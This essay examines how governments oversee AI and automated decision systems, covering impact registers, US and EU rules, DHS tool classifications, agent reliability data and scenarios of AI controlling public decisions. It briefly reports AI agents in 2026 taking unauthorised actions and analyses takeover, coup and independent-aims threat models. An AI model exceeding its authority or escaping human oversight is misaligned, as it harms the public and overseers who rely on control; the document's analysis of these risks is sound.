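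Other recent proposals disagree about where to begin. In *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists agrees with Green that states should first ask whether to use AI at all, and says too many skip to asking how to use it. Sill, an analyst at the Reason Foundation, is more favourable to adoption. In *Government agencies must be held responsible for negative outcomes* (2026), Sill thinks AI can free staff for complex cases if agencies combine it with clear rules, human oversight and enforceable accountability. Green would accept the need for enforceable accountability but would want evidence that the human oversight worked.

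### Registers and assessments in practice

Since 2020, Canada has required federal departments to complete an impact assessment before they automate all or part of a decision about someone. The department answers a questionnaire about the system, the data and the people affected, and the answers produce a score that places the system on one of four levels. The department must publish the results of the assessment. At the top two levels, a human must make the final decision.

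In 2024 Joanna Redden of Western University and her colleagues counted about 300 uses of AI and automated tools by Canada's federal government, which had published only 18 assessments at the time. Many of the tools didn't need an assessment, because they made no decisions about people or were older than the requirement, but anyone reading only the published assessments would have had a very incomplete picture of the government's AI use. The government has since published a register of more than 400 AI systems.

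The Netherlands opened a public register of government algorithms in December 2022, partly in response to the childcare benefit scandal. Two years later, the country's Court of Audit asked central government bodies about their AI and learned of 433 systems, only 5% of which were in the register. For more than half of the systems in use, the organisation had not assessed the risks. In Britain, government departments have had to publish records of their algorithmic tools since February 2024, but Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found only 33 records by January 2025.

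A public register helps people who are already suspicious of a system. A lawyer who learns from it that an office uses a risk score can ask for the score's inputs. But the register doesn't show whether the score is right, and an agency with a faulty system has the least reason to list it.

New York City went further in 2023 by requiring independent audits of hiring software. An employer that uses such software to score or select candidates must have had it audited within the past year, publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that the software is being used. The auditor compares how often the software selects people of different sexes and races. If it selects 30% of women and 40% of men, women have an impact ratio of 0.75. This is a much narrower test than the one in the benefits example, because the auditor doesn't have to establish who was qualified. The law also doesn't require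 an employer to stop using a tool with a low ratio.

Few employers appear to have complied. In 2024, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The law covers only software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. If an employer has posted no report, an outsider can't tell whether it is breaking the law or has no software that the law covers. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

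The city agency responsible for enforcement could have investigated, but it mostly waited for complaints and received two in two years. The state comptroller published an audit of the agency's work in December 2025. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one possible violation, while the comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17.

### The American class of high-impact systems

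The main rule for US federal agencies has the same weakness, because each agency classifies its own systems. The rule is *Memo 25-21* (2025), usually called M-25-21, from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies for the White House. It replaced a similar memo from the Biden administration.

M-25-21 applies extra safeguards to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action that significantly affects matters such as rights, safety or access to services. When the output is such a basis, OMB presumes that many uses are high-impact, including deciding who gets benefits, detecting benefit fraud, identifying suspects and assessing the risk posed by immigrants.

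Agencies must test a high-impact system before using it, assess its effects, monitor it and train its operators. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment. Agencies must also provide suitable human oversight and, where appropriate, a chance to appeal. They had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using the system.

The exceptions are broad. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would obstruct critical operations, and small, temporary pilots are exempt. The safeguards do not apply to intelligence agencies. OMB's definition of AI also leaves out software that only follows rules written by people. An American version of Robodebt could therefore fall outside M-25-21 altogether, because dividing a yearly income by 26 is such a rule. ICE removed the option to recommend release from its detention risk assessment, and in 2024 the Department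 of Homeland Security (DHS) likewise said it did not consider that assessment to be AI.

### The dispute over Homeland Security's tools

Law enforcement was DHS's most common use of AI in 2025, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reports that the department's January inventory listed 51 active uses as high-impact and 108 as not. It listed another 46 separately because OMB presumed they were high-impact but DHS had decided they were not. One was ELITE, a tool that helps ICE find people to deport. DHS said its outputs were only addresses in a standard format and not a principal basis for action.

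The fullest defence of this approach comes from the previous administration. In *AI at DHS*, Hysen (2024) explained how, as the department's chief AI officer, he had classified its systems under the earlier memo. He decided that the AI in the border surveillance towers did not affect rights because it only distinguished people from similar shapes, and border agents looked at every image before acting. He would have decided otherwise if the towers had predicted who was a smuggler or sent out agents without human review. Because of public concern, he still told the border agency to apply the safeguards to the towers.

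Froude argues that the alerts are a principal basis for action because they determine where armed agents go. M-25-21's wording gives her some support. OMB says a system can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight", and Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow* points out that "a principal basis" need not be the main one. DHS can still answer that an agent acts on the picture, not the alert. That answer is much weaker for ELITE, because an officer can see whether a picture shows a person but may have to knock on a door to find out whether an address is right.

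Hysen did classify ICE's Hurricane Score as affecting rights, even though officers made the decisions. The score rated how likely immigrants awaiting a decision were to abscond. The classification led to a review, which found that ICE had not tested the score enough for bias. Hysen's team then compared scores with what people actually did and reported no meaningful differences in accuracy by age, gender or nation of origin.

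Even this test did not check for an important fault. Mackler (2026), in *Immigration as a Test Case for Executive AI Governance*, explains that the score used information about how closely ICE was already monitoring someone. Stricter monitoring could raise a person's score, which could then justify still stricter monitoring. A score with this fault could affect every nationality equally and so pass a test for bias between groups.

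Some high-impact systems were in use before their safeguards were ready. ICE had used Mobile Fortify, a facial recognition app, since May 2025, but by January it had not finished the impact assessment or set up an appeal process. DHS updated its inventory in July, more than three months after the deadline. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found that DHS had filled in most of the missing information and retired the Hurricane Score. But DHS had also moved an identity app for travellers out of the high-impact class without giving a reason, and deleted the earlier description of the app's safeguards. ICE relabelled a licence plate reader as a pilot, although it had been operational since September 2025.

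DHS changed its AI policy in September 2026. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that the department now requires human oversight only for high-impact uses, whereas the previous policy also required it for AI used in any significant or final decision. DHS can therefore cite human review as the reason a tool is not high-impact, even though the policy then stops requiring that review. The department still prohibits arrests and refusals of benefits based solely on AI.

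The chief AI officer can now waive any requirement in Homeland Security's AI policy, even a prohibition, if the waiver is consistent with law and government-wide rules. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objects in FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* that such a waiver needs no independent review and has no expiry date. ICE said its use of AI remained subject to applicable governance and reporting rules.

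DHS publishes more than many agencies. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) reports that Congress's auditors found the required information in the January inventory, though the inventory included little about how well the enforcement tools perform. But Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026), in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, say that DHS and ICE have not met even the current administration's minimal standards. An inventory with every field filled in can still omit systems. Mackler reports that lawsuits over public records revealed about 42 AI tools at ICE in May 2024, when the public inventory listed 23.

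### What the EU will require, and when

The EU's AI Act requires much of what effective oversight needs. The developer of a high-risk system must design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act does not expressly require anyone to count how many wrong outputs the reviewers correct. It also sets no minimum time for each case, so an office could meet these duties on paper while giving each file 58 seconds.

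Public bodies must also assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. They have to describe who might suffer harm, how people will oversee the system and what will happen if something goes wrong, then notify a regulator. This requirement is closer to Green's first stage than M-25-21 is, but the public does not vote on the result. Agencies must register such systems in an EU database, although entries on policing, migration and border control go into a section the public can't see.

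The Act leaves room for a dispute like the one over "a principal basis". A developer can claim an exemption for a system on the high-risk list by arguing that it only does preparatory work and does not materially influence the decision. But systems that profile people are never exempt. A score like ICE's would therefore count as high-risk in Europe, while software that only sorts incoming documents might not.

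These duties were due to start in August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits, policing and migration, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies were supposed to follow were not ready. Meanwhile, agencies are still buying systems, and the Act as first passed gave public bodies until August 2030 to make older high-risk systems comply.

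### Whether any law covers a chatbot's political answers

An audit of a benefits office examines decisions about particular people, while an audit of an AI developer examines the company that builds the models. Illinois adopted a law in 2026 that provides for audits of AI developers. Such an audit would not find the option missing from the cleaner's form, because the city chose which options to include. If a developer had trained its model to favour one party, an audit of the city would probably not detect it.

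Laws on AI developers mostly deal with disasters. California's 2025 law, for example, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. That definition does not cover a slight political slant in millions of conversations.

European law comes closer. The AI Act bans deliberately manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm, but a somewhat flattering account of a government's budget would hardly qualify. The Act treats systems intended to influence elections as high-risk, but a company can say its general chatbot is not intended for that. Developers of the most powerful models must assess large-scale risks, which can include manipulation. The Digital Services Act also requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess risks to elections and pay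 for a yearly independent audit. These duties cover AI summaries in Google's search results more clearly than they cover a separate chatbot.

In the United States, the First Amendment would make it hard to punish a company for its chatbot's political opinions, though courts have not settled how far it covers AI output. Under M-25-21, AI used to block or limit protected speech is presumed to be high-impact, but the memo applies only to federal agencies. The federal government also has influence as a customer. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that are "ideologically neutral", and his order named diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to keep out. China's rules cover political answers most directly, but they require those answers to be slanted.

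Auditors would also struggle to define an error in a chatbot's political answers, because questions such as who is to blame for a recession often have no right answer, unlike what someone earned in March. They could still test for consistency, for example by asking about the same scandal with the parties' names swapped, and publish the results every month. Anyone with access to the chatbot can run such a test, and it doesn't require agreement on which political views are right. No law described here clearly requires this testing for ordinary political answers.

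### Which institutions can stop a system

Most of the bodies that could check a government's systems can either see inside them or stop them, but not both.

| Institution | What it can do | What it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courts | Order an agency to stop | Someone with a right to sue, and disclosure of the rules | Cases take years, and judges may defer to the agency |
| Legislatures | Ban a system, cut its funding or demand documents | Staff who can understand the documents | The majority may protect its own government |
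| Auditors-general | Report and recommend | Data, code and case files | Ministers may ignore the report |
| Inspectors and regulators | Recommend, and in some cases fine or prohibit | Access without notice, and technical staff | The government may dismiss them or cut their budget |
| Unions | Bargain, sue or strike | Members who see how the system works | Automation reduces their membership |
| The press | Publish what it finds | Leaks, public records and people willing to talk | It cannot order anyone to act |

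In February 2020 a court in The Hague stopped SyRI, a Dutch system that combined government records to find people who might be committing benefit fraud. Civil rights groups, two writers and the trade union federation FNV had brought the case. The government refused to disclose the risk model, and the judges held this against it. They ruled that the law behind SyRI was not transparent or verifiable enough to justify the intrusion into people's private lives. If courts elsewhere used the same reasoning, an agency that kept its model secret would risk losing the right to use it, and claimants would not have to prove that the hidden model was faulty.

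Auditors-general usually have the access that claimants lack. In 2022 the Dutch Court of Audit examined nine government algorithms and found that only three met all its basic requirements, but it could not switch off the other six. Inspectors working inside a ministry are similarly limited. ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026) describes an inspector general's review of five high-impact systems that help the American tax service decide what to examine. Two had no impact assessment, and four had no records of data-quality tests. The tax service promised to finish the assessments by November 2026, seven months after OMB's deadline to comply or shut the systems down.

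Inspectors can check only a few systems at this level of detail. The tax service alone listed 225 uses of AI in its inventory. In FedAgent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement*, a fellow of the libertarian Cato Institute said he found it extremely difficult to tell from the Justice Department's inventory who was auditing the tools.

A government can also weaken these bodies without abolishing them. Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025. A federal judge later ruled that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them. The DHS civil rights office reviewed Hysen's proposed classifications of the department's systems in 2024. In March 2025 DHS moved to dismiss nearly all of that office's staff. The same month, Trump ordered an end to collective bargaining at many federal agencies, and unions have challenged the order in court.

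The bodies in the table also depend on one another. Journalists need officials who will talk, courts need evidence from auditors or journalists, and auditors need a legislature that will act on their reports. In Xinjiang, where the ruling party controls the domestic press, courts, auditors and legislature, foreign newspapers published leaked details of the police platform, but no Chinese court or legislature used them to stop the detentions.

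## How likely the whole scenario is

The police platform in Xinjiang shows how much a state can do with fairly simple software and reviewers who mostly confirm what it flags. But human officers still made the arrests, and the party's leaders could have switched the platform off. AI systems could control both public narratives and official decisions without effective human oversight only if six conditions held in one country at the same time.

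| Condition | Does it hold in late 2026? | Present state |
|---|---|---|
| Agents do officials' work capably and reliably | Partly | They finish many long tasks but fail too often to decide cases alone |
| They have access to records and authority to act | Partly | Agencies match records widely, but an official usually signs the decision; the UAE plans to go further |
| They reach most of the public | Not yet | In 48 markets, 10% of people get news from chatbots every week and 1% mainly from them |
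| Human review is weak | Often | Many reviewers lack the time, documents or authority to correct errors |
| Appeals and audits are weak | Often | Few people appeal, and the EU has postponed its main duties for public bodies to December 2027 |
| Nobody can reverse course | Not in democracies | Courts and governments stopped Robodebt, MiDAS and SyRI; in Xinjiang only the leadership could stop the platform |

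Review and appeals can be weak even without advanced AI. Australia's Robodebt scheme, for example, calculated welfare debts using little more than annual income divided by 26 to estimate fortnightly income. Better AI agents would therefore be introduced in many offices where oversight already fails.

### What agents can do, and how reliably

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. In May 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded half the time on tasks of at least 16 hours. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* notes METR's warning that measurements at that length are noisy. In January, METR (2026) had already said that few of its tasks were still too hard for the latest models. At an 80% success rate, Mythos Preview could complete tasks of only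 three to four hours; Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives four.

METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) relays a report that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The models did worse where the work required judgement. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Deciding whether a family's troubles justify an emergency payment is probably more like these tasks than like writing code.

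An 80% success rate is far too low for official decisions. An office with 100,000 cases would get 20,000 wrong. A claim passes through about seven stages between intake and payment, so an agent that got each stage right 80% of the time would handle only 21% of claims without a mistake (0.8⁷). To handle 99% of claims correctly, it would need to get each stage right about 99.86% of the time.

However, most benefit decisions take minutes rather than hours, and agents do better on shorter tasks. In METR's figures, Mythos Preview's odds of success were 1 to 1 (50%) on 16-hour tasks and 4 to 1 (80%) on 4-hour tasks, so a task a quarter as long had four times the odds. If that pattern continued, the model would reach 99% success, or odds of 99 to 1, on tasks of just under ten minutes (16 hours divided by 99). This estimate is rough. If the model reached 80% at three hours instead of four, the same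 calculation would give less than four minutes.

The official needed about ten minutes to check the tenant's wage slips. An agent that made only one mistake in 100 such checks might do better than many offices do now, but the one-in-100 figure for ten-minute tasks is an extrapolation. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objected in May that there was no data at 95% or 99% success. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that AI systems had almost as much difficulty with two-minute tasks as with half-hour ones. The estimate is therefore least trustworthy for tasks of about this length. METR's original tasks were also software problems that a computer could score, and Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that very few of them penalised mistakes.

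Results from real work are lower. Naam calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure upwards for faulty tools and for tasks that were unclear or impossible. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October the company's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs but only 25% of jobs writing code for the systems that run finished models. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, which could explain part of the gain.

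Office work gives similar results. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation, and none met the organisation's standard for employees. In a test that uses real spreadsheets and reports, including California's Medicaid spending, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of questions correctly on all five attempts. That figure is OpenAI's own, reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). The model was wrong at least once on the other 37.5%, so a claimant's result might depend on which attempt the office used. Work that looks finished can also need substantial correction, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026), and a reviewer with 58 seconds could easily miss the mistakes.

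None of these tests covers benefit decisions, and their results may soon be out of date. Going from 16 minutes to four hours takes about four doublings, or 16 months at METR's earlier rate of one every four months. Naam replies that OpenAI's real-work figure grew much more slowly between June and October. The blogger thezvi draws the opposite conclusion in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, based on a METR investigation. The investigation found that AI progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed and that AI's contribution probably explained most of the increase. Anthropic redacted some of the key evidence, and Naam cites two economists who attribute much of the acceleration to higher spending.

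METR's time horizon trend looks more reliable than its estimate for any single model. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied METR's assumptions about human working times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, while individual models' horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The expectation that agents will stay unreliable for long is therefore a weak reason to doubt the scenario.

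A reliable agent also has to stay within its instructions. In 2026 AI agents, including some of OpenAI's, took actions nobody had authorised. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some training after one such incident while it strengthened security, testing and monitoring. Pausing training mainly delays a company's work, but if a ministry paid pensions through AI agents, stopping them for a month would leave pensioners unpaid unless its staff could still do the work.

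### How one failure could lead to the next

Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that the connections between the economy, culture and the state can spread harm as easily as they contain it. A government can regulate a company that harms the public, and a newspaper can expose a government that fails to. But tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to influence both legislation and public attitudes. An AI company that grows rich by replacing workers could likewise lobby for laws that let it replace more of them.

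A remedy in one area can create a weakness in another. If AI takes over most paid work, a government could tax the companies that own it and pay everyone an income. People would then depend for money on a government that no longer needed their taxes. A state that gets the power to protect the public from manipulative AI content also gains power over what people may say. Nobody has to plan any of this, because companies want profits, states fear falling behind their rivals, and individuals find the systems useful.

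The process might start when a city hands benefits assessments to an AI agent and lays off half its caseworkers. The agent wrongly refuses people with irregular pay, but its letters give plausible reasons, so few people appeal. The city publishes the low number of appeals as evidence that the agent works. Reporters cannot find a caseworker who has read a recent file. A resident who asks a chatbot whether the refusals are fair gets an answer based on the city's press release, because hardly anyone else has written about them. No candidate raises the subject at the next election, and the council extends the agent to housing and drops random checks of its decisions to save money.

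The weakest step in the scenario is the assumption that hidden errors would weaken opposition. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI models may be more persuasive than champion debaters, but a chatbot would struggle to convince the cleaner that she earned twice what her payslips show. Her neighbours would be easier to convince, because they have not seen the payslips and may already believe that most people who lose benefits were cheating.

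A self-reinforcing process can level off. Suppose the city loses ten people who could have exposed errors, such as caseworkers, auditors and reporters. The errors they would have caught help justify five more job cuts, then 2.5, and so on, with each round half as large as the one before. The total loss approaches 20. If each round is instead 80% as large as the one before, the total approaches 50. The losses continue until nobody is left only if each round is at least as large as the last.

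Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to think that one loss leads to another. To show that people would permanently lose control, they would also have to show that the later losses do not shrink. They list measuring such effects as future work.

### How a scandal brings a system down

A failure that harms more people also produces more witnesses. If each person wrongly refused had a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a lawyer or journalist who pursued the matter, the chance that at least one would find such help would be about 10% among 100 victims and more than 99% among 5,000.

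The Dutch childcare scandal grew in roughly this way, from one lawyer's clients to the government's resignation, but the correction took almost seven years. The scandal also helped bring about the public register of algorithms, which made later systems somewhat easier to challenge.

Language-model agents could make this kind of correction harder, because their victims may have suffered different errors. A scandal also doesn't bring back staff who have left. In Arkansas, applicants were left in a queue when an algorithm stopped and nothing could take its place. A city that keeps some caseworkers practiced at doing the work themselves can switch off a faulty agent, and voters can reasonably demand that it does.

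### What the rival views predict

Harari's best argument is that people will hand authority to AI because it gives better advice, so AI would not need to rebel to gain control. He thinks even dictators could lose power this way.

Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose influence even if every AI system does what its owner asks and no bad ruler is in power. This could happen while the economy is booming, so people would get no warning from the usual statistics. They quote the researcher Andrew Critch, who estimates a 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI and dies out as a result. That is a personal estimate of a much larger catastrophe than the one considered here, and it should carry little weight as a forecast for public administration.

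In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that organisations adopt a technology much more slowly than inventors improve it. Factories, for example, took decades to reorganise around electric motors. They expect organisations to demand evidence before handing over decisions where mistakes are dangerous, and they think more and more jobs will consist of controlling AI. The companies that Faster, Please! describes fit this account, because they still hesitated to trust agents after the Mythos result.

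This argument applies less well to governments. A company that relies on a bad agent loses customers, but a benefits office that does so may save money while the agent's errors harm claimants. Australia and Michigan used clearly unreliable tools to automate accusations against hundreds of thousands of people. Narayanan and Kapoor take such harms seriously, and say that if AI is a normal technology, mass surveillance, concentrated power and the decline of democracy matter more than the catastrophes that worry many AI researchers.

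Farrell thinks the debate over whether AI is a "normal technology" or an epochal change misses something. He sees AI as a means of reorganising relations among people, comparable to markets, bureaucracy and democracy, according to the Blavatnik School of Government (2026), which hosted his lecture on the subject in May. His view explains better than the others why software as simple as a drop-down menu can shift power from a caseworker to a programmer. It is less helpful for predicting what would happen if agents became much more capable than the people around them.

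Writers at Forethought and elsewhere worry that a few people could seize power suddenly, using AI systems in place of the soldiers and officials they would once have needed. Sole access to the most capable systems would help them, and a forecaster quoted by thezvi points out that AI companies already have stronger models than they release. This is a real concern, but the present gap is much smaller than the one a company's managers would need to overpower a state.

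These views are easier to test where they disagree.

| View | What it implies that the others do not | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Harari | Rulers lose power to the AI they installed | Rulers of highly automated states stay firmly in control |
| Kulveit and colleagues | People lose influence although AI obeys and nobody plots | Governments stay responsive after AI replaces most paid work |
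| Narayanan and Kapoor | People keep the important decisions for decades after AI could make them | Many governments soon let agents decide benefits or visas alone |
| Farrell | Power shifts between groups of people even if AI stops improving | Power shifts only where AI becomes more capable |
| Forethought | A small group could take over suddenly, even where courts and the press work well | Coups still need thousands of willing people |

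The UAE's two-year plan to move half its government services to agents will be an early test of Narayanan and Kapoor's view, if outsiders can learn which decisions the agents make.

### Why multiplying the probabilities misleads

Several of the six conditions have the same causes, so multiplying their separate probabilities would probably understate the chance that all six hold. A budget cut can remove reviewers, appeal officers and auditors in the same year, and a ruling party that controls the courts usually controls the press as well. If each condition had a 30% chance of holding in some country ten years from now, treating them as independent would give 0.3 to the power of 6, or about 0.07%.

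Suppose the country's institutions have a 25% chance of becoming weak and a 75% chance of staying strong. Suppose also that each condition has a 90% chance of holding if they become weak and a 10% chance if they stay strong. Each condition still has a 30% chance overall (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1), but the chance that all six hold is now about 13% (0.25 × 0.9⁶), more than 180 times the sceptic's figure.

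These numbers are invented, and the real links between the conditions could also make the outcome less likely. More capable agents would make fewer errors and could help people write appeals, and a scandal that exposes weak review may lead to better audits. The whole scenario cannot be more likely than its least likely condition. If there is a 2% chance that nobody in a country could reverse course, the scenario has at most a 2% chance there, however closely the other conditions are linked. For democracies, the argument should therefore concentrate on the condition that nobody could reverse course, which has the least evidence behind it.

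### Capture, drift and independent aims

Capture is the most likely of the three versions in autocracies, and China has gone some way towards it. Its government decides which chatbots people can use and restricts what those chatbots say about politics, and its police have effective facial recognition. It still needs people to make arrests and run offices. AI will probably help such governments control their populations with fewer staff. A state that hardly needs staff is much less likely in the next few years, because rulers would have to trust both the AI agents and the engineers who maintain them.

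The whole scenario is unlikely in a democracy while rival AI developers, the press and the courts remain independent, because a government or company would have to capture all of them. Capture of a single agency or a popular chatbot is much more likely, and the Grok case shows that this can require little access. The whole scenario becomes more likely if an elected government first dismisses inspectors, intimidates the press and ignores judges. A sudden AI-assisted coup looks unlikely today, but there is no past case from which to estimate its chances.

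Drift is the most likely version in democracies, and its early stages are already visible in offices where reviewers approve decisions they have no time to check. The evidence does not show that drift becomes irreversible. Michigan stopped its automatic fraud findings in less than two years, and Australia stopped Robodebt in about four. Both could stop because people understood the software and their governments could manage without it. If agencies lose that understanding and the ability to work without the software, later reversals will be slower and more expensive, and some may fail.

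Autocracies may lose more control to AI systems before anyone notices, since fewer people can safely report an error. Their leaders can order a system shut down without waiting for a court, but only once they learn that something is wrong. A leader who fears losing control also has a strong reason to keep human officials who can check the systems' outputs.

The claim about independent aims has the least support. Whether it is true depends more on the technology than on the form of government, although an autocracy would have fewer people in a position to contradict an AI system that misled its ruler. The incidents of 2026 show that agents can exceed their authority while carrying out a task, but not that an agent has persistently pursued a goal of its own. Developers replace their models every few months, however, so the lack of such evidence today is only weak reassurance about the agents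 that governments may use in 2030.
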